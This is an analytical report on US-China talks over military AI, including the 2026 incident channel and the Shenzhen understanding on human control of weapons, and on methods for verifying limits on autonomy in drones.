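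CNAS would also let either side suspend most of the rules at any time. This may weaken the agreement less than it appears to, because CNAS's tabletop exercise suggested that such measures may do little in a full-blown crisis anyway. If a government had to announce the suspension, other navies would at least know that its drones might no longer keep their distance.

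## What have talks between the United States, China and other rivals achieved?

American and Chinese experts have discussed military AI unofficially since 2019, and their governments have held official talks on and off since 2024. The official talks have produced a sentence about nuclear weapons, a promised channel for AI incidents, and an understanding about military operations that the public knows about mainly from a television interview. American and Soviet officers negotiated the 1972 rules for encounters at sea in person, but no comparable negotiation on military AI appears to be under way.

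### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing began an unofficial, or Track II, dialogue on AI and national security. They had held 14 rounds by mid-2026. Many participants used to work in government. In the early years Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the Chinese team, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the American one. Later American members include Ryan Hass, who had organised a state visit by Xi Jinping, and David Edelman, who took part in a UN expert group on cybersecurity. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua is one of their Chinese counterparts.

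The teams meet quietly in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Each team explains how its country decides whether to use AI in national security, and together they look for uses that both would rule out. By early 2024, they agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The first two points leave existing gaps open, since governments already accept the law and can interpret "appropriate" as they like. The nuclear point is more specific, and Biden and Xi adopted a very similar position later that year.

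Hass and Edelman explained the purpose of the dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a UN conference. Edelman said that officials seldom have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject, so outsiders can work out ideas that governments are free to adopt or disown. They think the talks have lasted because both countries fear that AI could start a conflict neither wants, but they don't claim that the countries trust each other. Hass added that some meetings seem to achieve nothing and others suddenly achieve a lot.

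The participants' joint publications usually present each side's views separately. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, for example, has one American and one Chinese author, each giving a national perspective. The members' lists of proposed measures, such as Kahl's and Sun's, follow the same format. It is less impressive than a joint text, but it makes disagreement easier to see.

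Other unofficial talks are less well documented. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, worked on a dialogue between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. The Neemrana Dialogue, which has brought retired Indian and Pakistani officials together since 1991, is an older model for talks between those two countries, though it usually covers Kashmir, trade and nuclear weapons. Serving officials attend Track 1.5 talks, which can give the talks more influence but also makes them easier for a government to stop. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, ran such a series with China on nuclear weapons for about fifteen years until it lapsed in 2019. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which no officials attend, continued through the pandemic and several changes in American policy.

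### Two glossaries

The two teams found they could not always tell what the other meant by basic terms. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they compared six, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". Each team compiled its own glossary, drawing on its government's publications where it could, rather than try to agree on common definitions, which would probably have been vague. Brookings (2024) published the American glossary on 30 August 2024, added nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026, and links to the Chinese ones. None of the definitions is official.

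The governments' definitions differ most over autonomous weapons. The American team uses the Pentagon's definition, which includes weapons with a human supervisor who can override them. Chinese diplomats in Geneva have concentrated on weapons that nobody can stop and that learn new behaviour by themselves. A naval gun that fires automatically while an officer watches is an autonomous weapon in the American glossary but falls well outside China's proposed ban. If the two governments agreed to restrict "autonomous weapons" without agreeing on a definition, each could honestly accuse the other of cheating.

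Some terms have no natural equivalent. "Intelligent weapons" is common in Chinese military writing, but the American team had to borrow a definition of intelligence from a 2008 American technical framework for unmanned systems. Other terms translate easily but mean different things to each side. The American experts define "strategic stability" as a condition, never permanent, in which neither side has a rational incentive to attack the other. Xi uses the phrase for the relationship as a whole, which an American officer could misread as a statement about missiles. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi spoke in Shenzhen in November 2026 of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity.

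The glossaries cannot remove such differences. Negotiators may prefer an ambiguous word that both governments can accept, but those who have read both glossaries will at least know it is ambiguous.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI in November 2023, and the two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans, who wanted to discuss safety and raised China's misuse of AI. Yang Tao, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of North American affairs, led a delegation that complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration did not hold a second round.

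Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, since the two sides arrived with different ideas about the agenda and the intended result. Hass was not in the Biden administration, but the two governments' separate accounts support his description. Better preparation might have produced an agreed agenda, but it would not have removed the dispute over technology restrictions, which the Chinese side had good reason to raise in any meeting about AI.

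On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the statement about nuclear weapons, so neither can easily say that the other misreported it.

Both governments gave up little by making the statement, because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. Neither side can verify that the other complies. Still, the statement may become more useful as weapons get faster. A government that later considered automatic retaliation would have to abandon a public commitment by its own head of state. The statement also gained some importance in June 2026, when Trump rescinded Biden's internal guidance on the subject. Trump does not appear to have disowned the promise to China.

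### The incident channel of 2026

Trump and Xi announced in Beijing in May 2026 that official talks would resume. Hass pointed out that the two leaders already knew they would meet in Washington in September, and argued that they would not have raised expectations unless they wanted some progress by then.

American and Chinese economic officials discussed AI in New York shortly before the September summit. Xinhua called the exchanges candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system there and left out controls on chip exports, which had dominated the Chinese side's complaints in Geneva.

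Bessent soon said that Vice Premier He Lifeng had agreed to an emergency hotline. A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm this on 24 September, and its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred the question to other departments, according to TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？* ("Has China agreed to a US-China AI safety dialogue?"). By 26 September both governments had published nearly identical announcements.

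*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements of a dialogue on AI. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel "for SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel "for AI incidents". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese announcement doesn't use it.

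The difference could affect who uses the channel. An officer who knows only the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" might think that the channel is for runaway models, not for a patrol drone whose fairly simple software has failed. Bessent's description does not settle whether the channel covers such a failure. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted prompt warnings of serious incidents involving either side's models, and that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Berkowitz had raised the same doubt about thresholds in September.

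In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November US-China AI dialogue discuss?"), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what remained to be decided. Leading participants in US-Chinese Track II talks and people close to the Chinese negotiators told the commentary's writer that time had been short and that details would wait until November. The writer wanted the two sides to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents they must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report. A rule on failures to report would make the channel much stronger than a hotline, which normally does not oblige anyone to call.

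The American glossary's definition of an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" could help. It covers two cases. In the first, a fault in a military system sets off a chain reaction that governments cannot quickly stop. In the second, a government's use of AI leaves leaders unsure which of their own actions would escalate the crisis, or whether the other side's actions are deliberate. The second case would include a drone that rams a ship for unknown reasons, but it is hard to apply quickly because officials would have to judge how confident the other government is.

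On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) covered the same speech but, despite its headline, did not report a meeting. On 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still said the next session was set for that month. By early December there appeared to be no public report that it had taken place. The officials may have met quietly or missed the date that both governments had announced.

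Economic officials have done most of the visible work on this channel, and they are probably the right people to keep talks going while the two governments bargain over tariffs. But no public information links the channel to either country's armed forces, and a naval captain who sees an uncrewed boat approaching needs an answer from the other navy within minutes.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

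Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the meeting lasted an hour, and Trump's opening remarks covered Iran, trade and farm exports. The leaders can't have spent long on the details of military AI. The next day Bessent described their understanding on CNBC, as AsiaOne reported, and gave three versions of it:

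- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version covers every military decision. The other two cover only major ones, and the third covers only the moment of launch. Bessent was speaking in an interview, so it would be unfair to read his words as strictly as a treaty. But the three versions are the fullest public account of what the two presidents agreed, and they permit very different things.

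The word "major" is the biggest loophole. A bombing campaign is obviously major and a single drone strike presumably isn't, yet one strike on the wrong ship could start a war. A better test, based on the American glossary's definition of escalation, is whether at least one participant considers the threshold significant. Shooting down one crewed aircraft would then be major if the other side thought so, and a government could not excuse it by saying it had used only one missile.

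"Involved" could describe someone who approves each target, watches a screen, or switched the system on a week earlier. The American glossary's definition of "meaningful human control" is much stricter. It requires operators to make informed and conscious decisions, to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful, and to have proper training and a tested weapon. An officer who approves strikes on forty buildings in two minutes is involved, but would struggle to meet that standard.

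The word "autonomous" also makes the second and third versions of the understanding contradict each other. In the American glossary, autonomy includes systems that achieve their goals with "minimal supervision". If one officer supervised software that directed an entire air campaign, the third version would allow the campaign because a human is involved, but the second would forbid it because the software is still autonomous by the glossary's definition.

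The table applies the broadest and narrowest versions to five cases.

| Case | A human in "any" military decision | No "major" operation launched without a human |
|---|---|---|
| A drone loses its radio link and attacks a vehicle it has selected | Forbidden, unless the launch order counts as involvement | Allowed |
| An officer approves forty targets in two minutes | Allowed | Allowed |
| A general sends 5,000 drones that choose their own targets | Forbidden, unless the general's order counts | Allowed |
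| A frigate in automatic mode fires at an incoming missile | Forbidden, unless switching on the mode counts | Allowed, since defensive fire does not launch an operation |
| Software starts a missile attack on another country without an order | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless switching on the software counts |

On the narrowest reading, the understanding rules out little except a machine that starts a war by itself. That is worth ruling out, particularly if leaders come to believe they would lose a war by waiting for a human decision. The understanding goes beyond the Lima statement because it also covers conventional weapons. But it requires less than the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons, which applies whether or not an operation is major, so the United States would not have to change any weapons to comply.

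The Chinese side may understand the agreement differently. In Shenzhen, Xi urged cooperation with Washington on the security risks of AI and said that humans should stay in control of it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His statement covers civilian as well as military AI and has no exception for minor operations. It is also vaguer, and China's defence ministry has tended to limit similar statements to "relevant" weapon systems, a word as open to interpretation as "major". Trump's public summary was even more general than Xi's. He said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

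It is therefore unclear whether Beijing accepts Bessent's wording. His account deserves some credit because in September he announced the hotline before China would confirm it, and a matching Chinese text followed within days. But Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that over a week after Shenzhen, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and could publish an agreed sentence there.

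Putin joined the other two leaders in Shenzhen for a separate declaration. The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions. The dialogue could still have a modest use if it led Russia to promise that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have already said this, so all five permanent members of the Security Council would then have made the promise.

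### Did unofficial talks lead to official results?

The strongest evidence that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helped official talks is the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear decisions. The dialogue's members had already agreed on this when they wrote about their work in early 2024, several months before the statement, and they had said they hoped to make official talks easier. American officials could have learned from them that Chinese experts would accept such a sentence, and so that it was worth proposing.

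But the United States did not need Brookings to suggest the idea, which was already part of its nuclear policy. In May 2024, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. The dialogue may have made China more likely to agree, but no public document shows that it did. The case that the dialogue influenced the incident channel is weaker still, since governments have used hotlines since 1963 and could have thought of another one on their own.

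The effects of unofficial talks during the Cold War are easier to trace through documents. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including China, the Soviet Union and the United States, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. Later Pugwash conferences brought American and Soviet scientists together regularly. In 1962 some of them proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, known as black boxes, to detect secret underground nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev took up the proposal in a letter to John F. Kennedy that December. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so their 1963 treaty left out underground tests and did not require the boxes.

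The Dartmouth Conference began in 1960 as a meeting of prominent American and Soviet citizens. In 1993 some of its members started a dialogue between factions in Tajikistan's civil war. Several of the Tajik participants later joined the official peace negotiations, where they could directly use what they had learned, and those negotiations produced an agreement in 1997. In the US-Chinese case, most of the visible movement has been from government into the unofficial talks, which former officials such as Kahl joined after leaving government.

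Sceptics doubt whether such people can speak freely or be heard. The Soviet participants in Pugwash and Dartmouth needed their government's permission to attend. Chinese academics who discuss their country's military with Americans also have reason to stay close to the official position, which makes them less candid but perhaps a better guide to what Beijing might accept. The Americans can speak more freely, but after a change of president they may know little about what the White House will do. Edelman concedes that a Track II dialogue can never have better access than official talks.

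Governments may also use the talks for their own purposes. They can use an unofficial meeting to test an offer, collect information, or appear cooperative while refusing official talks. Participants may become less critical because they want to be invited back. Discretion lets participants explore ideas, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether any of this is happening. Most of what the public knows about the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, for example, comes from its hosts.

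The incident channel offers a chance to test the dialogue's influence on officials, who still have to decide what counts as an AI incident. The experts' glossaries contain definitions unusual enough to recognise. If one appeared in an official text, outsiders could trace it to the experts, much as historians traced the black boxes to Pugwash.

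## Why is it hard to verify limits on autonomy in weapons?

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on exactly what it means for a human to be involved in an attack, neither could easily check whether the other's forces were following the rule. Each would need evidence of how the other had used a weapon at a particular moment.

### One drone with two settings

Suppose country A has a strike drone with two settings. On the first, the software finds a vehicle, sends a picture to an operator and waits for approval to strike. On the second, it strikes without approval. A has promised country B to use only the first setting, and B wants to check.

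B's satellites can count the drones on an airfield and measure their wings, but the airframe is the same in both settings. If A lets inspectors open a drone, they will find a camera, an explosive charge, a radio and a processor that can run AI. None of these parts is suspicious, because the operator needs the camera and radio to see the target, and the processor may also steer the drone when jamming blocks satellite navigation.

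If B sees footage of a drone turning towards a truck and hitting it, B can't tell whether someone 30 kilometres away approved the strike first. B could listen for radio traffic, but an encrypted signal might carry an approval or only a battery reading. Radio silence wouldn't prove that no one approved the strike, because the operator may have done so before losing contact. An analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment told 24 Kanal in August 2026 that Ukrainian drones can finish a strike after Russian jamming cuts the link.

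A might let B's programmers read the code. If it contains both settings, they learn only that A could break its promise. If A has deleted the second setting, A can reinstall it after the programmers leave. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that updating software is far quicker than building another missile or uranium enrichment plant.

Russia's V2U drone, for example, can search for and select targets using AI, according to Ukraine's defence intelligence agency (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Its operators can also fly it manually over a Ukrainian mobile phone network (UNITED24 Media, 2025). The Ukrainians had recovered examples and could list the parts, including an Nvidia processor. But Calibre Defence (2025) noted that the camera and processor also let the drone navigate by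 comparing the ground with stored photographs, and advised caution about how well it selects targets. Investigators who recover a drone can therefore establish what it was able to do more easily than what it did on its last flight.

### Why counting and measuring do not work

Full autonomy is a way of using a weapon, so inspectors have no extra part to find. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that turning a remotely controlled weapon into a fully autonomous one could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch".

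Limits on autonomy are also hard to verify because the software, like cyber tools, is easy to copy. A state could delete the forbidden program in front of inspectors and keep another copy on a memory card, and no inspection could rule this out.

Verification is also difficult because engineers usually cannot tell from a trained AI model's weights what it will do in a new situation. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that make up most of the model. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that a targeting model trained on pictures of forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Nuclear inspectors have had easier questions to answer, such as whether a missile was a Soviet SS-20, which the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned, or an SS-25, which it did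 not. The two looked the same from outside, but inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers are studying how models reach their outputs, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

This difficulty matters more for some promises than for others. B would have to predict how the model behaves to check that a drone never attacks ambulances, but it might only need to examine a few lines of ordinary code between the model and the warhead to check that the drone waits for approval.

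Inspection also reveals secrets. If B inspects the code that makes a drone wait for approval, it might learn which frequencies the drone listens on and how to jam them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that inspectors need a way to separate evidence of compliance from everything else they could learn. One candidate is a zero-knowledge proof, which can show mathematically that a program ran as declared while keeping the program secret. But these proofs are slow to generate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which proving a single run of a medium-sized language model took 803 seconds on a data-centre chip. A drone's vision model would be much smaller, and the proof could be generated after the strike, but it would still not establish that the approval came from a person.

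Finally, civilian and military software overlap. The same program can keep a camera drone pointed at a cyclist or an armed drone pointed at a soldier. Kahl, writing in Sisson's collection, describes a "double-distinguishability problem". First, AI software with military uses is likely to be present in both civilian and military networks, so finding it does not reveal its purpose. Second, as Kahl noted about drone exercises, AI is hardly visible from outside even on military equipment. Inspectors would also have to tell apart the settings of the two-setting drone, because both use AI to find targets and only one breaks the promise.

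### Sealed records of each strike

Gubrud and Altmann, both physicists, concluded that nobody could verify in advance that a weapon had no autonomous option. They proposed checking afterwards whether a person had ordered each attack. Their method relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021) reduces the Book of Genesis to a hash of 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the code.

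For A's drone, the scheme would work like this:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A sealed device on the console calculates a hash of the recording and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because inspectors know its hardware and software.
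3. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the drone, which also logs when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes and times. A keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, when a recording no longer has military value, the organisation can ask for it, calculate the hash again and compare the two.

If B complains that A's drone destroyed one of B's trucks at 14:05, A has to produce a recording of the order that it sealed before 14:05. A can't fabricate one afterwards, because its hash would not match any in the inspectors' files. If the drone struck without human approval, there should be no matching order.

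The organisation could also choose recordings at random, as Altmann (2024) suggests in *Verification Is Possible*. If one sealed recording in a hundred showed an attack without proper approval, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Random selection also has the diplomatic advantage that nobody has to make an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand challenge inspections, but none has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A random sample cannot include strikes that A never recorded, so the organisation would also need to take strikes that victims and journalists report and look for the matching recordings.

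The hash proves that nobody has altered the recording since A sealed it, but A could have sealed a staged recording. A could also use drones that it never registered and deny owning them. An operator who approves every target would pass a check that only establishes whether a human gave the order. But the recording would show how long the operator looked at each target, so inspectors could see the three-second approvals, which outsiders now learn about only from leaks.

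One-way drones are a bigger problem, because the glass box is destroyed when the warhead explodes. Altmann would have the drone send its data to the console before impact, but enemy jamming may block the transmission. An honest operator could then be left with an incomplete record. Altmann also expects the cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons. This is plausible for a large reusable aircraft, but less so for the drones that Russia and Ukraine build by the million for a few hundred dollars each.

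The treaty organisation's database contains times as well as hashes. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole it would get only "strings of gibberish", which is true of the hashes. But from the times, an enemy could learn when and how often A's consoles gave orders to fire, and so when its crews were busiest. Daley raises a similar concern about monitoring AI laboratories, whose routine reports could reveal the timing of their experiments. Collecting the data only every few months would make it less useful to an enemy. The recordings would reveal more, including the quality of the drone's camera and the layout of the operator's screen.

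There appears to be no public record of anyone building or testing a glass box for weapons. In 2024 Altmann was still calling for simulations, hardware trials and a systematic study of cheating. Most of the components exist, since armed forces routinely record remotely controlled attacks and hash functions are in everyday use. In related work on nuclear arms, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would use cryptography to track individual warheads while keeping their details secret. States could try sealed records without a treaty. The A Coruña text already recommends audit trails, and Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes as a confidence-building measure.

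### Inspecting only the trigger

Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors look at only part of a weapon's software. The inspected state would open the subsystem that releases the weapon and keep the rest closed. Inspectors would assume that the closed part contains AI and check whether it can send an order to fire. If such orders can come only from the operator's channel, inspectors don't need to understand the targeting model. The state would have to reveal the design of the weapon's trigger and some of its communications, but could keep its navigation and image recognition secret.

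This would catch a drone whose software can fire without approval, at least on the day of the inspection. It would miss a false operator, such as a program at A's base that sends approvals automatically in place of a human. It would also require new designs, because existing systems are often too interconnected to divide this way.

Inspectors could detect later changes by hashing the approved code and comparing hashes on their next visit. But militaries also have legitimate reasons to update software, and every update would change the hash. If the approved code contains both settings, A might be able to switch between them without changing the hash, unless the hash also covers the drone's configuration. A device that checked continuously would detect changes sooner, but Lamberth and Scharre warn that an innocent update just before a conflict could then set off an alarm.

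Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor trained to recognise the faint electromagnetic signals a drone's electronics emit when they run approved code, and to report unfamiliar ones. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. Nobody seems to have shown that it works on a drone in flight, near radars and jammers. False alarms could also overwhelm inspectors. If the sensor wrongly flagged one drone in a hundred each day, a fleet of 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms.

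Manufacturers could instead build the approval rule into a chip that nobody can reprogram. This would stop A from switching settings with an update, but A could still replace the chip, and would have to do so to fix any fault in the rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers attaching verification devices to the AI chips in drones. According to the paper, a state could stop the checks at any moment, but they might last if both sides wanted them and each could respond in kind if the other stopped.

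### Limits on what inspectors can see

Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating a weapon's hardware rather than its software. If states fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, however they are controlled. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because it was too hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

| Rule | Would catch | Would miss | Checks would reveal |
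|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum payload | Drones that can carry a large warhead | Swarms of small armed drones | Weapon mounts and carrying capacity |
| Maximum range | Long-range strike drones | Short-range drones that a truck or ship brings close to the target | Engine and fuel or battery performance |
| Maximum number | Large stockpiles and mass launches | Hidden stores, and civilian drones that troops arm later | The size and location of the force |
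| A working command link | Drones that no operator can reach | Drones that can receive orders but don't wait for them | Radio design |
| No AI processor | Drones that need fast image processing | Small drones that can manage with an ordinary processor | Electronics and their suppliers |

The first three rules would limit the damage a drone can do on either setting, so inspectors would not need to know which setting it used. But they would also restrict drones that a person controls, which armies value. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would have been the easiest to verify, since bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible, but that it is no longer realistic because around 40 countries own armed drones.

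The last two rules concern autonomy more directly. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) considers the lack of any means of receiving commands strong evidence that a drone acted alone. Investigators would have to check for a fibre-optic cable as well as a radio, because some drones in Ukraine receive commands by cable. Kallenborn considers the absence of an AI chip similarly strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly, and may be enough for a small drone.

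The number of drones in an attack is a weaker clue to autonomy than it once seemed. Altmann suggests that investigators look for swarms that would need an unrealistic number of operators, but *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian unit assigns a whole raid to one operator. Russia has used the V2U in groups of two to about six, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). One person could supervise a group of that size, so only much larger swarms would be suspicious, and some of those may be following preprogrammed routes.

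### Tests, wreckage and witnesses

**Witnessed tests.** A could let B's observers pick a drone from a warehouse, cut its radio link without warning and see whether it attacks a dummy truck. This would catch a faulty approval rule and discourage A from preparing one special drone for visitors. It would miss a hidden second setting, however many times they repeated the test. The usual statistics for error rates assume that the weapon behaves the same way in service as in trials, but A could make it behave differently. The observers would also learn how the drone responds to jamming, which would be useful to B's air defences.

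Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which a state would struggle to conceal. The argument still seems likely to hold for swarms that attack warships, but it is less convincing for small drones, which an army can test in simulations or in a war it is already fighting.

After an incident, investigators can examine the wreckage for flight logs, stored images and the radio. They can also compare when a target appeared with when the weapon reacted. A response within a fraction of a second would suggest that no person approved that particular target, though an operator might have approved the whole area earlier. A state could program a delay of a few seconds to make the response look human, but the weapon would lose some of the speed that made autonomy attractive.

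Kallenborn acknowledges that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Investigators may also lack reference copies of a military drone's software, though they often have them for commercial drones. The country that recovers the wreck learns more from an inquiry than the owner would like, but the owner already runs that risk whenever it loses a drone.

In the best-known case, which is still unresolved, a UN report alleged in March 2021 that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The wording doesn't establish whether an operator chose the targets. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone autonomously, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. A sealed record, or a flight log from a recovered drone, might have settled the question.

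**Human sources and intelligence.** If thousands of crews used the forbidden setting, some would probably talk about it, and foreign services might intercept their orders. Gubrud and Altmann propose requiring soldiers and citizens to report violations. Such sources could reveal a common practice that technical inspectors had missed, much as Israeli officers told journalists how briefly they checked Lavender's targets. They would probably miss a setting that a small team kept secret for use on the first night of a war. Governments also hesitate to publish intelligence because the accused state could work out who had talked or which messages had been intercepted.

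Intelligence gathering may be almost the only way to check promises about nuclear command, such as the Lima statement, because there is no wreckage to examine and a test would expose a state's most secret systems. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, a scholar of Asian security, called any use of AI in nuclear command "really hard to verify" in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026).

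### How much evidence is enough?

The US National Security Commission on AI called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". If verification means proving that no drone could strike without approval, the commission was right. But governments have often accepted less. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. That shows states sign agreements they cannot check, though not that they keep them. Gubrud and Altmann point to bans that states regularly respect without formal checks, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. Armies can easily do without these weapons, but would find it much harder to give up a drone that still works when the enemy jams its radio.

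Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, offered a more useful standard, which Mittelsteadt adopts. Verification is effective if it detects a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater the benefit. Building hundreds of secret missiles takes years, so inspectors have time to find them. But A could switch its whole fleet of drones to the second setting in one night, and inspectors would confirm it from sealed records months after the battle. A wartime ban on that setting therefore fails Nitze's test if the setting gives A a large advantage.

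Peacetime rules are easier to verify. Suppose two states, A and B, agree that their patrol drones will fire near each other's ships only on a human order. A would gain little from one unapproved shot, and B would know when and where it happened. Sealed records, radar tracks and wreckage could together show whether A's explanation was credible, although probably too late to calm the first hours of a crisis. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann go further and claim that records, inspections and national intelligence would together be enough to deter cheating on a full ban. That is doubtful because a force can change its software quickly.

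Technical evidence cannot settle how much doubt a government should tolerate. A dispute over inspections helped keep a ban on underground nuclear tests out of the 1963 treaty. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about acceptable uncertainty. Opponents of an agreement can always cite one more way to cheat as proof that it is unverifiable. Altmann says governments have sometimes used this argument to avoid opposing arms control openly.

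Daley recommends joint technical tests before negotiators commit to positions. Testing could start cheaply with a few large, reusable patrol drones fitted with glass boxes, and the two sides could try to forge each other's records and check what sensitive information the records revealed. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing verification methods for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Weapons software changes too fast for a programme that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that the participants can revise as they go.

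## Under what conditions have states limited weapons, and does military AI meet them?

States have kept some weapons bans for more than a century without inspections, and have dropped other limits within weeks of a war starting. Political scientists have several theories about why, and those who have applied them to AI doubt that governments can limit military AI as a whole, so they look for narrower limits.

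### Horror, usefulness and clear lines

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare attempts to limit weapons, ranging from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. In their account, governments want a limit when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising relative to its military value. Whether the limit lasts depends on four more conditions: a clear line between what it allows and forbids, forces that can obey it in practice, a way for each side to see what the other is doing, and few states whose cooperation is essential.

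A weapon's military value matters most in whether states limit it. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else serves the same purpose. In 1139 Pope Innocent II forbade the use of crossbows against Christians, but they were in widespread use by the end of the century.

The Second World War shows why a clear rule helps states limit weapons. Britain and Germany both tried at first to avoid bombing each other's civilians, but allowed attacks on military targets near cities. On 24 August 1940 several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed. Both countries also held large stocks of mustard gas, yet they hardly used gas on the battlefield. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can settle on "no gas" without discussing it, whereas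 "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. Gas also stayed in central stores, so a lost aircrew could not break the rule by mistake.

"No AI" is not a comparable rule, because people disagree about what counts as AI. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to promising, in the late 19th century, to fight without industrialisation. Governments then did limit particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets, but they could hardly have kept railways out of war.

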